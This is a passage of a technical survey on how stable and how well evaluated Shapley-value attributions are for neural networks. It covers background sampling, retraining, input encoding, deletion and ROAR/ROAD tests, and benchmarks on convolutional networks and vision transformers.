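The packages differ most in which Shapley values they are designed to compute. shapr, an R package with a Python version, implements the conditional approach of Aas and colleagues, while shap, Captum and innsight normally compute marginal values. Attributions from shapr can therefore differ from theirs even without estimation error. shapr also has to estimate how the inputs depend on one another, and users can choose among several statistical models for this. Two shapr users can therefore get different attributions for the same network and data, even if both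 sample enough coalitions to remove the random error.

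## What changes when the computation is repeated

Two people who apply the same Shapley method to the same task can get different attributions for four main reasons. The estimator may sample different coalitions, and the software may draw different background data. One of them may have retrained the network, which changes its weights. Preprocessing may also encode the inputs differently, for example by replacing exact ages with age groups.

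Hwang and colleagues call the result explanation multiplicity: repeated runs of one method give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

### Five runs of the same explanation

Hwang and colleagues used four main datasets on income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks on each dataset. The networks were a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer, which turns each column of a table into a token and combines the tokens through attention.

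One seed controlled the training of the model, and another controlled the choice of 100 background rows, so the researchers could vary either while keeping the other fixed. Five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each prediction. The researchers chose the background in several ways:

- Random sampling draws 100 rows from the training data.
- Prediction-stratified sampling draws rows evenly from groups with low to high predicted probabilities.
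- Compress Then Explain picks 100 rows that together resemble the full training data.
- K-means replaces the training data with 100 cluster centres.

Results were least stable on Give Me Some Credit, one of the four datasets, where the task is to predict serious payment problems within two years. The table shows how often two runs of KernelSHAP on the same FT-Transformer gave different results.

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Leading input differs, random background | Leading input differs, compressed background | Top three differ, random background |
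|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | not reported | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 49% |

With random backgrounds, the five runs did not all agree on the leading input for 68% of the 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit test set. KernelSHAP used all 1,024 coalitions of the ten inputs for each explanation, so each explanation was exact for its own 100 background borrowers, and coalition sampling cannot explain the disagreement.

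For several types of model on this dataset, feature rankings were less stable for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for predictions near 0.5.

The refused loan described earlier comes from German Credit and is an extreme case. No input was in that applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs, and existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant, three inputs were in the top three in at least four runs.

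### Why the usual distance showed almost nothing

Researchers often measure stability by the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions, $\|\phi - \phi'\|_2$. Hwang and colleagues added two measures based on ranking the inputs by absolute attribution. The first, the Jaccard distance, compares the two sets of top-three inputs. It is the fraction of all inputs in the two sets that appear in only one of them, so replacing one input gives 0.5, replacing two gives 0.8 and replacing all three gives 1.

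The second measure, rank-biased overlap, covers the whole ranking but puts more weight on the top:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac1d$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the share of the first $\ell$ inputs that the two rankings have in common. The distance is one minus this value.

To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they divided a total attribution of $T = 0.4$ among the inputs using a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. Each of the top $r$ inputs, about a third of them, receives an average share $s$ of the total, and each of the others a smaller share $t$. The typical distance between two such explanations is

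$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl(1 - r s^2 - (d-r)\,t^2\bigr)}{\kappa+1}}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ makes the random shares vary less. For rankings, the researchers used a Mallows model, which starts from one ranking and shuffles it. The probability of a shuffled ranking is proportional to $q^k$, where $k$ is the number of pairs of inputs that have changed order. With $q = 0.4$, a ranking with one swapped pair is 0.4 times as likely as the original.

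The threshold was the lowest typical distance found across a range of settings for each random model. With 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, 49% of the FT-Transformer's pairs exceeded the threshold for the top three.

Part of this contrast arises because the two thresholds are not equally strict. For ten inputs, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. Explanations with random backgrounds were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used all the training data, so hardly any pair could have exceeded that threshold. The ranking threshold is so low that replacing a single input in the top three is enough to exceed it. The 42.9% figure for the leading input uses no threshold, so the difference in strictness does not affect it.

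### Close attributions

Small changes can alter the ranking of inputs whose attributions are nearly equal. Take the network $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ with the input (1, 1) again, and suppose the background data contain three equally common inputs.

| Background input | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 |

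A run with 100 randomly drawn background inputs ranks $a$ first if it draws (0, 0) more often than (1, 0), and ranks $b$ first if it draws (1, 0) more often. Two runs therefore disagree about which input ranks first almost half the time, although the typical distance between their attributions is only about 0.09. With 10,000 background inputs, the distance falls to about 0.009, but two runs still disagree about half the time.

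If two exact attributions differ slightly, enough background data will determine their order. In this example, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of $0.82/\sqrt{K}$ with $K$ background inputs. Even with about 6,700 background inputs, a true gap of 0.01 would equal only one standard deviation.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that their results also occur because different inputs have similar attributions. Many average attributions on the Give Me Some Credit dataset were small, which is consistent with this, but the researchers did not measure how much attributions differed between inputs within single explanations. Increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs of explanations with different top three inputs from 49% to 19%.

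### Stable is not the same as accurate

K-means backgrounds made repeated runs agree much more closely, because the algorithm finds nearly the same cluster centres each time. But the explanations were often further from those computed with the full training data.

In the example above, the centre of the three background inputs with a single cluster is always (0.5, 0), so every run gives attributions of 1 and 1, which are wrong by 0.17. The original version of DeepSHAP had the same problem because it used the average background input as its baseline. A single randomly drawn background input gives very unstable attributions, but they average out to the correct 0.83 across runs.

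For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from the full-background reference in 89% of comparisons using K-means, 6% using random backgrounds and 16% using Compress Then Explain. Across all five model types, the top three differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons using K-means, and the average Euclidean distance from the reference was roughly three to eight times as large with K-means as with random backgrounds.

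For the neural networks, the background may not account for the whole distance between the sampled and reference runs, because the outputs implied by the sums of attributions also differed in some of these runs, by as much as 0.22 for the FT-Transformer. Using cluster centres as the background also defines a different value function. K-means attributions can be exact for that function, but few users would choose it for its own sake.

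### Sampled coalitions and the seed that did not work

German Credit has 16 inputs and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024. Hwang and colleagues found that setting KernelSHAP's coalition seed did not fix which coalitions the program drew in this case, so they could not separate the effect of the coalitions from that of the background.

The results with the largest backgrounds suggest how much sampling coalitions mattered. When all 790 training rows were used as the background, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. On the Diabetes dataset, where KernelSHAP could use every coalition and every training row, this share rounded to zero.

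Recording a seed makes an attribution reproducible only if the seed controls every random draw. Users can test this by running the program twice with the same seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) made KernelSHAP repeatable by resetting the random seeds before each explanation.

Sampling is a bigger problem with many inputs. Hwang and colleagues also explained networks that classify heart rhythms from 278 inputs, again with 1,024 coalition values. The leading input differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. They set KernelSHAP to keep ten inputs and assign zero to the rest, and two runs typically shared only about five of their ten.

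### How much background data a deep network needs

DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions, so for a fixed network all its variation comes from the background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this variation in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The network had two hidden layers and was small by modern standards. For each background size, they drew 100 random backgrounds and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients.

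| Measure | 100 background patients | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation of the size of one patient's age attribution | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Agreement on which quarter of the ranking each variable belongs to | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on the exact order of neighbouring variables | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances, in units of predicted probability. The two agreement scores range from 0 to 1 and compare rankings of the variables over all patients. A spread of 0.11 is large, given that only about 9% of the patients died. Yet Yuan and colleagues found that shap's documentation recommended a background size of 100 rows.

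The most and least important variables kept their places better than those in the middle. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because variables in the top or bottom quarter can leave it in only one direction, while those in the middle quarters can move up or down. Yuan and colleagues tested only one dataset and network, so their results do not establish how much background data is enough for others.

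The mix of classes in the background matters as well as its size. A random background of 100 patients in this study would contain about nine who died, but the number could easily be five or thirteen. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes in the background. This removes the variation, but it also changes what the attributions measure, because the comparison is then with a group in which half the patients died.

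### Retraining the network

Retraining a network with a new seed changes its weights and its exact Shapley values, so two sets of attributions can disagree even though each correctly describes its own network.

On German Credit and Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues found that changing the training seed generally altered the explanations more than changing the background did. On the two larger datasets, the background mattered more. One likely reason is that a small dataset constrains the fitted model less. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, also found that the SHAP values of different models varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and agreed better with more, although they tested no neural networks.

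Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, reported some of the most striking figures for networks. They trained networks of the same architecture several times, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate, which sets how many units the training procedure randomly switches off. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of that pair is

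$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For SHAP explanations, average consistency was 0.33 for a large convolutional network that reads chest X-rays. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, it ranged from 0 to 0.07, except for an ensemble, which scored 0.22. A support vector machine, whose training normally leads to a single solution, scored 0.94.

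This measure can exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose one network always gives a certain pixel an attribution of 0.001 and the other always gives it 0.002, while all other attributions match. The classifier can tell the two apart perfectly, so consistency is 0, but a reader would draw the same conclusions from both. Watson and colleagues also showed X-rays where the differences lay partly over the heart and lungs, which is more worrying, but they showed only a few examples.

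Rankings give a more practical measure of consistency. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) applied DeepSHAP to networks that identify virus-infected cells from their proteins, fats and other molecules. They trained each network ten times. Molecules with the best average ranks mostly stayed near the top but sometimes fell to the middle. Others ranked low in most runs and high in a few, so a researcher who trained only one network could mistake them for important molecules.

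Different rankings can be equally useful for prediction. When Claborne and colleagues kept only the top 10% of molecules from each network, a random forest trained on them still separated infected from uninfected cells almost perfectly. Many molecules probably carry much the same information, so networks can rely on different ones and be equally accurate. The datasets had only 60 and 120 samples, which may have made the rankings less stable.

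Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. On tabular data, the most important inputs generally overlapped less across networks when the initial weights varied than when the data order or dropout did. The differences were smaller on images. The researchers used Integrated Gradients and three other methods instead of SHAP, so this is indirect evidence about Shapley values.

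Some apparent reversals may come from the choice of output. Bensmail (2025, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*) retrained a deep network that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue. Most of its SHAP explanations agreed after retraining, but a minority pointed in the opposite direction. These explanations were for the score of one class. If a network has a score for each of two classes, its predicted probability depends only on the difference between them. An input that lowers the tumour score by 1 and the other score by 3 raises the predicted probability of a tumour, yet its attribution for the tumour score is negative. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

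Comparisons between retrained models should also use the same test cases. In an experiment with 50 retrained models, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) classed the order of 37% of input pairs as unstable when each model had its own test set, but 23% when all the models shared one. These proportions may differ for neural networks.

### Encoding the inputs differently

A program that sorts ages into groups might replace each age with the midpoint of its group before passing it to the network. Patel proves what this does to KernelSHAP if the model itself stays the same. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, $B$ the background data and $q$ the function that replaces values with midpoints. Then, for the same sampled coalitions,

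$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\, x,\, B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\, q(x),\, q(B))$$

Grouping therefore has the same effect as changing both the input and the background. The proof works for any model, including a neural network, because applying $q$ before or after mixing present and absent values gives the same hybrid input.

In the worked example with the baseline (0, 0), suppose we replace each value of $a$ with the midpoint of its group, either 0.25 or 0.75. The input becomes (0.75, 1) and the baseline becomes (0.25, 0). The attributions change from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 each, so $a$ no longer has the larger attribution, although the network's weights are the same.

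Patel's experiments used a random forest that predicts income, so the effect sizes may not carry over to neural networks. Grouping age into three bins of equal width typically changed its attribution 59 times as much as it changed between two runs on unchanged data. But the feature rankings hardly changed, and the top three features were usually the same. The pattern was reversed on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so a stability test needs to measure both the sizes of attributions and their rankings.

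### What more computation removes

| Source of variation | Does more computation remove it? | What the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | Yes, completely if every coalition is used | Nothing |
| Sampled background data | Yes, completely if every row is used | Which dataset is the right comparison |
| Retrained weights | No | Whether the question concerns one network or the training procedure |
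| Encoding of inputs | No | Which form of the input to explain |

Halving the sampling noise takes about four times as many coalitions or background rows, which can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics card to run KernelSHAP once for the 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with only 100 background rows.

Claborne and colleagues recommend using repeated retraining to show how much the attributions can vary from one network to the next. Averaging the attributions across networks is riskier, because the average may not describe any of them. When Bensmail refitted a published procedure for finding disease markers on 20 resamples of its data, the top 50 genes after averaging included at most 23 of any single model's top 50. A bank that has to explain a decision needs attributions for the network that made it, so it should keep that network's weights.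 It can then repeat the explanation and report the median and range of each input's attributions and how often the input ranked in the top three, as Hwang and colleagues do for the refused loan.

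## Tests that remove inputs, and benchmarks on image networks

For most image networks, nobody can compute exact Shapley values or say in advance which pixels should matter. Researchers therefore test attributions by removing parts of the image and recording how the output changes. If an attribution is faithful, removing the parts it ranks highest should change the output more than removing others. Several tests score attributions this way, and their results often conflict.

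### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test covers the parts of an image with a filler such as grey, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the network's output after each step. The score is the average height of the resulting curve. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts with a fully covered image and restores the parts in the same order, so a high score is good.

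Suppose a network outputs the probability that a photograph shows a gull, and the photograph is divided into four patches showing the head, the wings, the sea and the sky. With all four covered, the output is 0.1. Uncovering both the head and the wings adds 0.6, but uncovering only one of them adds nothing. Uncovering the sea always adds 0.2, and uncovering the sky never changes the output. The exact Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for the head, 0.3 for the wings, 0.2 for the sea and 0 for the sky. The table compares the ranking by these values with one that puts the sea above the wings.

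| Ranking | Nothing covered | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wings, sea, sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Head, sea, wings, sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The second ranking does better on the deletion test, even though the sea has a lower Shapley value than the wings. Once the head is covered, the wings add nothing, so covering the sea next lowers the output faster. The exact Shapley ranking does better on the insertion test, where restoring the wings right after the head immediately raises the output by 0.6. A random order averages 0.40 on both tests.

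Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a benchmark for images and text, combine the two ideas. They remove inputs once from most to least relevant (MoRF) and once from least to most relevant (LeRF), and calculate the area between the two curves:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Bigl[f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps. When the filler is the same, the LeRF curve is the insertion curve in reverse order, so the score equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. It is 0.20 for the exact Shapley ranking and 0.16 for the other ranking.

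All these scores depend only on the order of the attributions, so values of 100, 99, 2 and −50 for the four patches would get the same scores as the correct values.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation also takes the sizes of the attributions into account:

1. Pick a random set of inputs of a fixed size.
2. Replace them with the filler and record how far the output falls.
3. Add up the attributions of the replaced inputs.
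4. Repeat with new sets, and calculate the correlation between the sums and the falls.

The gull example has six ways to cover two patches. Over these six, the exact Shapley values have a correlation of 0.71, and no other attributions do better. A correlation of 1 is impossible because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce the way the head and wings depend on each other. A low score can therefore come from interactions inside the network as well as from mistakes in the attributions.

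### Unfamiliar images

A photograph with grey areas is unlike the images most networks were trained on. A network's output may fall because of this difference rather than because the photograph has lost evidence for the class. Li and colleagues' results for the convolutional network ResNet-50 suggest that this effect can be large. In the table, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer.

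| Ranking | Average fall in output, most relevant first | ABPC |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |

Removing pixels at random lowered the output almost as much as removing them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. The area between the curves cancels most of the drop that comes from removing any pixels, so random removal scores nearly zero. Using this area instead of the drop in output also changes the best-scoring method from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.29 across all the pairs of network and method that Li and colleagues tested.

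KernelSHAP also calculates its attributions from images altered in this way. Using the same filler for the attribution and the test makes them consistent, but both then measure how the network responds to grey patches. Another fix is to fine-tune the network on incomplete images, as Covert and colleagues did for vision transformers, but the test then applies to the fine-tuned network.

### Retraining with ROAR

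In ROAR (remove and retrain), from 2019, the experimenter computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the attributions are judged to be. The test takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five removal levels requires fifty rounds of training.

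The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one used to compute the attributions. Suppose that inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal and that the original network relies mainly on $a$, slightly on a third input $c$, and not at all on $b$. Marginal Shapley values rank $a$ and $c$ highest. If the experimenter removes those two, the retrained network can use $b$ in place of $a$ and loses little accuracy. Conditional Shapley values split the credit between $a$ and $b$, so the experimenter removes both and accuracy drops sharply. ROAR would therefore score the conditional values higher, although the marginal values correctly show that the original network ignores $b$.

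ROAR, like conditional Shapley values, arguably addresses which inputs carry information about the label. It is less suitable for auditing a network that is already in use.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an attribution method marks the gull precisely, each altered training image of a gull contains a gull-shaped grey area. The new network can learn to recognise that outline and stay accurate, so the precise attributions get a poor score.

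### ROAD's replacement pixels

ROAD (remove and debias), from 2022, hides the outline and needs no retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Some of those neighbours are missing too, so it solves for all the missing pixels together. For example, if a single row contains a pixel of brightness 10, two missing pixels and a pixel of brightness 40, the missing values must be 20 and 30, because each is then the average of the pixels beside it.

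The original network can process these images without hard edges distorting its output, and the noise makes it harder to detect which pixels are artificial. However, ROAD turns a large filled area into a smooth blur, which is also unusual in a photograph. If only the middle of a white wing is missing, ROAD restores most of it from the surrounding pixels, so much of the evidence remains.

### When the metric repeats the method

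A test can favour a method because the two do nearly the same calculation. The clearest case for Shapley values is the weighted $R^2$ score. Stiller and colleagues used it as one of their measures for OperatorSHAP and its competitors, because it needs no reference attributions. They drew 10,000 coalitions from KernelSHAP's distribution and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

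where $\bar v$ is the average coalition value. The numerator is the squared error that KernelSHAP minimises, and the denominator does not depend on the attributions. Among all attributions with the correct total, the exact Shapley values therefore get the highest score, apart from sampling error. This follows from the definition, whatever the network does.

The worked example $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ has two coalitions to fit, $a$ alone with value 1 and $b$ alone with value 0.

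| Attributions of a and b | Error for a alone | Error for b alone | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 (exact Shapley values) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4/3 and 2/3 (DeepSHAP) | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 0 (wrong total) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exact values score highest among the three rows with the correct total of 2, but their score is only 0. Attributions of 1 and 0 get a perfect score because the formula leaves out the full coalition, where their sum would be 1 instead of 2. A ranking by $R^2$ therefore depends on first deciding that additivity matters and that KernelSHAP's weights are right.

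The score also doesn't reliably indicate estimation error. The table shows some of Stiller and colleagues' median results, measured against reference values from a much larger sample. RegressionMSR is a newer sampling estimator.

| System and output | Players | Estimator | $R^2$ | Correlation with reference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water | 64 | OperatorSHAP | 0.57 | 0.996 | 0.09 |
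| Burgers' equation | 256 | RegressionMSR | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Burgers' equation, yes-or-no output | 256 | RegressionMSR | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.22 |

The most accurate attributions have the lowest $R^2$. In the last row, assigning zero to every player would have produced a smaller error than the estimator did. One likely reason for the high scores is that KernelSHAP's distribution mostly draws very small and very large coalitions. Any attributions with roughly the right total predict that small coalitions are worth little and large ones a lot, even if they divide the credit badly among the players.

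The score can still detect a complete failure. KernelSHAP's failed estimates for 1,024 players on Burgers' equation had a median $R^2$ of −2.5.

Deletion tests have a similar bias. Li and colleagues note that LIME's calculations partly overlap with MoRF and ABPC, since LIME also covers parts of the input and fits a model to the results. LIME scored well on those tests for language networks, but it was also among the best on the other metrics, so the overlap cannot fully explain its scores. *DeepFaith* (2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics into a common framework and derives an objective for explanations from it, so high scores on the same metrics would mainly show that the optimisation worked.

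*NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods. It evaluates coarse maps by removing whole regions, because removing single pixels would not suit their resolution. Agreement between metrics that remove inputs in different ways is better evidence than a high score on one metric.

### The August 2026 benchmark

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) asked whether rankings of attribution methods from convolutional networks also hold for vision transformers. They ran 13 methods across eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. Only GradientSHAP had SHAP in its name. The others included Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE. RISE covers random areas of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output for the masked image. Two attention-based methods ran only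 on ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer.

Nishankar and colleagues computed their scores with Quantus, a Python library with more than 30 evaluation metrics, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). They measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness to small changes in the image, how concentrated the attributions were, and computing time.

#### Pointing at the object

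The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. The boxes were large and usually central, so a random pixel landed inside about 61% of the time.

| Network | Design | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
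| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced image | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a grid | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, larger network | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

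GradientSHAP's score fell from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.70 on ViT-B/16. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, these scores are about 0.79 and 0.23. Grad-CAM kept its high score on ViT-B/16 but did worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues trace the below-chance result to linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and that spread the network's final features more evenly over the image.

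In the pointing game, the average correlation between the method rankings of two networks was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where about 0 would mean unrelated rankings and 1 identical ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A ceiling effect probably lowers these correlations, because eight of the eleven methods on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 and small differences decided their order.

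Nishankar and colleagues also measured what share of the attribution lay inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18, and no method exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 on the looser test to 0.51 on this one. They did not apply the stricter test to GradientSHAP.

As with expert annotations, a low score on these tests does not necessarily mean the attribution is wrong. For example, vision transformers may use the background more than ResNet-50 does.

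#### Faithfulness scores close to zero

Average faithfulness correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks, and GradientSHAP's ranged from −0.020 to 0.050. The researchers ranked the eleven methods that ran on every network and used a Friedman test to check whether average ranks differed more than chance would explain. They found no sign that any method was consistently better ($p = 0.57$).

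The settings explain much of this. For each image, the researchers used 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each covering less than half a percent of the image. With 20 sets, attributions unrelated to the output would produce correlations scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25. Quantus uses 100 sets by default, which would reduce the standard deviation for unrelated attributions to about 0.10.

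Nishankar and colleagues point out that every average lies well inside the scatter of single images. That comparison overstates the noise in the averages, because averaging 1,000 independent images should reduce the noise to about 0.007. An average of 0.085 would be far from zero. It might reflect a small real effect on one network, or an error shared by many images, for instance because the program used the same random sets for them. The Friedman test is stronger evidence, and it shows that no method did consistently better across networks. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the highest average of all on EfficientViT-B1 and the second lowest on PVT-v2.

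The researchers also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it but kept the signs of the changes in output, so correct negative attributions can lower the score. XAI-Bench's faithfulness formula has the reverse flaw. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which also uses Quantus, switches absolute values off for every metric except one that measures robustness. Scores that two groups report for the same Quantus metric may therefore not be comparable.

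A second metric, the faithfulness estimate, masks 448 pixels at a time in order of attribution. It came closer to separating the methods, with $p = 0.011$, or 0.055 after correcting for five metrics. The researchers treat this as inconclusive.

#### Robustness

The clearest statistical result for GradientSHAP is on max-sensitivity, the largest relative change in the attributions when the image changes slightly. GradientSHAP scored 0.96 on ResNet-50 and 1.42 on ViT-B/16, while RISE scored 0.33 and 0.19 (lower is better). GradientSHAP and LIME were the only methods whose average rank was significantly worse than RISE's. Random sampling may explain part of GradientSHAP's score, because its attributions can differ between two runs on the same image.

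#### Limits

The published results come from one random seed, and max-sensitivity was calculated from only three altered copies of each image. The networks differ in both design and size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. With eight networks, the statistical test could detect only large differences between methods. The benchmark did not include KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, so it provides no evidence about them.

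The paper reports max-sensitivity and concentration to three decimals, but all fourteen of GradientSHAP's scores on these metrics outside ResNet-50 end in a zero, while other methods' scores seldom do. The GradientSHAP scores may have been rounded to two decimals earlier. Outsiders cannot check this until the researchers release the raw results, which they plan to do when a journal accepts the paper.

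### Benchmarks with more Shapley methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. Its benchmark, LATEC, scores them with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. It uses three datasets and three networks for each type of data. The metrics have no common scale, so the study compares ranks instead of raw scores. The table shows some of the ranks for photographs, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

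| Metric | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Insertion | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| ROAD | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Infidelity | 12 | 11 | 17 |

Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change after a random alteration. KernelSHAP came last on this metric, although its objective is similar. A similar formula evidently gives no advantage when the test and the method alter the image differently. The gap between KernelSHAP and the other two methods narrows under ROAD, which suggests that their lead on deletion and insertion depends partly on the filler used for missing pixels.

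Across all eleven faithfulness metrics, DeepSHAP had an average rank of 4.8 on images, GradientSHAP between 5 and 6, and KernelSHAP 14.3. The order reversed on point clouds, where KernelSHAP averaged 7.0 out of 14, GradientSHAP 8.0 and DeepSHAP 8.2. Klein and colleagues advise against assuming that one SHAP method will perform like another, and recommend using several.

The results for scans need more caution. Three of the eleven metrics, including faithfulness correlation, give the same ranking of all 17 methods, and that ranking mostly follows the order in which the paper lists them. It looks as if the methods tied and the software ranked them by their position in the list. On the other eight metrics, the average rank is 5.5 for GradientSHAP, 7.6 for DeepSHAP and 10.6 for KernelSHAP.

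KernelSHAP's poor results on images do not show that it estimates Shapley values badly, because it attributed the output to large areas, defined by a grid or superpixels, while the other two methods attributed it to individual pixels. Klein and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's performance depended strongly on how they drew these areas. Thousands of pixels share each KernelSHAP value, so when a deletion test removes pixels one group at a time, the values don't determine which of those pixels to remove first.

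*Playing the network backward* (2026) shows the same contrast within one experiment. KernelSHAP, with 80 superpixels, scored 0.965 on the pointing game, against 0.789 for SmoothGrad and 0.635 for Integrated Gradients. Large superpixels make it easy to hit the object but hard to rank the pixels inside it, so KernelSHAP did less well on a pixel-flipping test, a form of deletion where lower scores are better. It scored 5.81, about the same as Integrated Gradients at 5.83 and clearly worse than SmoothGrad at 5.17.

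### Where the benchmarks agree

LATEC and the 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues seem to disagree about whether rankings of attribution methods carry over to other networks. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that they usually do, but they averaged over many metrics, left out localisation, and used older network designs, with one transformer for each type of data. They also named Grad-CAM and its relatives as an exception, and the rankings of these methods changed most in the 2026 benchmark.

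The two benchmarks also disagree less about GradientSHAP's robustness than their summaries suggest. Klein and colleagues call it one of the most robust methods, with an average rank of 4.2 on images. Its best ranks came from three related metrics that the 2026 benchmark did not use, and it ranked seventh on max-sensitivity, where Integrated Gradients ranked first. The 2026 benchmark also found Integrated Gradients more stable than GradientSHAP on seven of the eight networks, and both benchmarks found LIME unstable.

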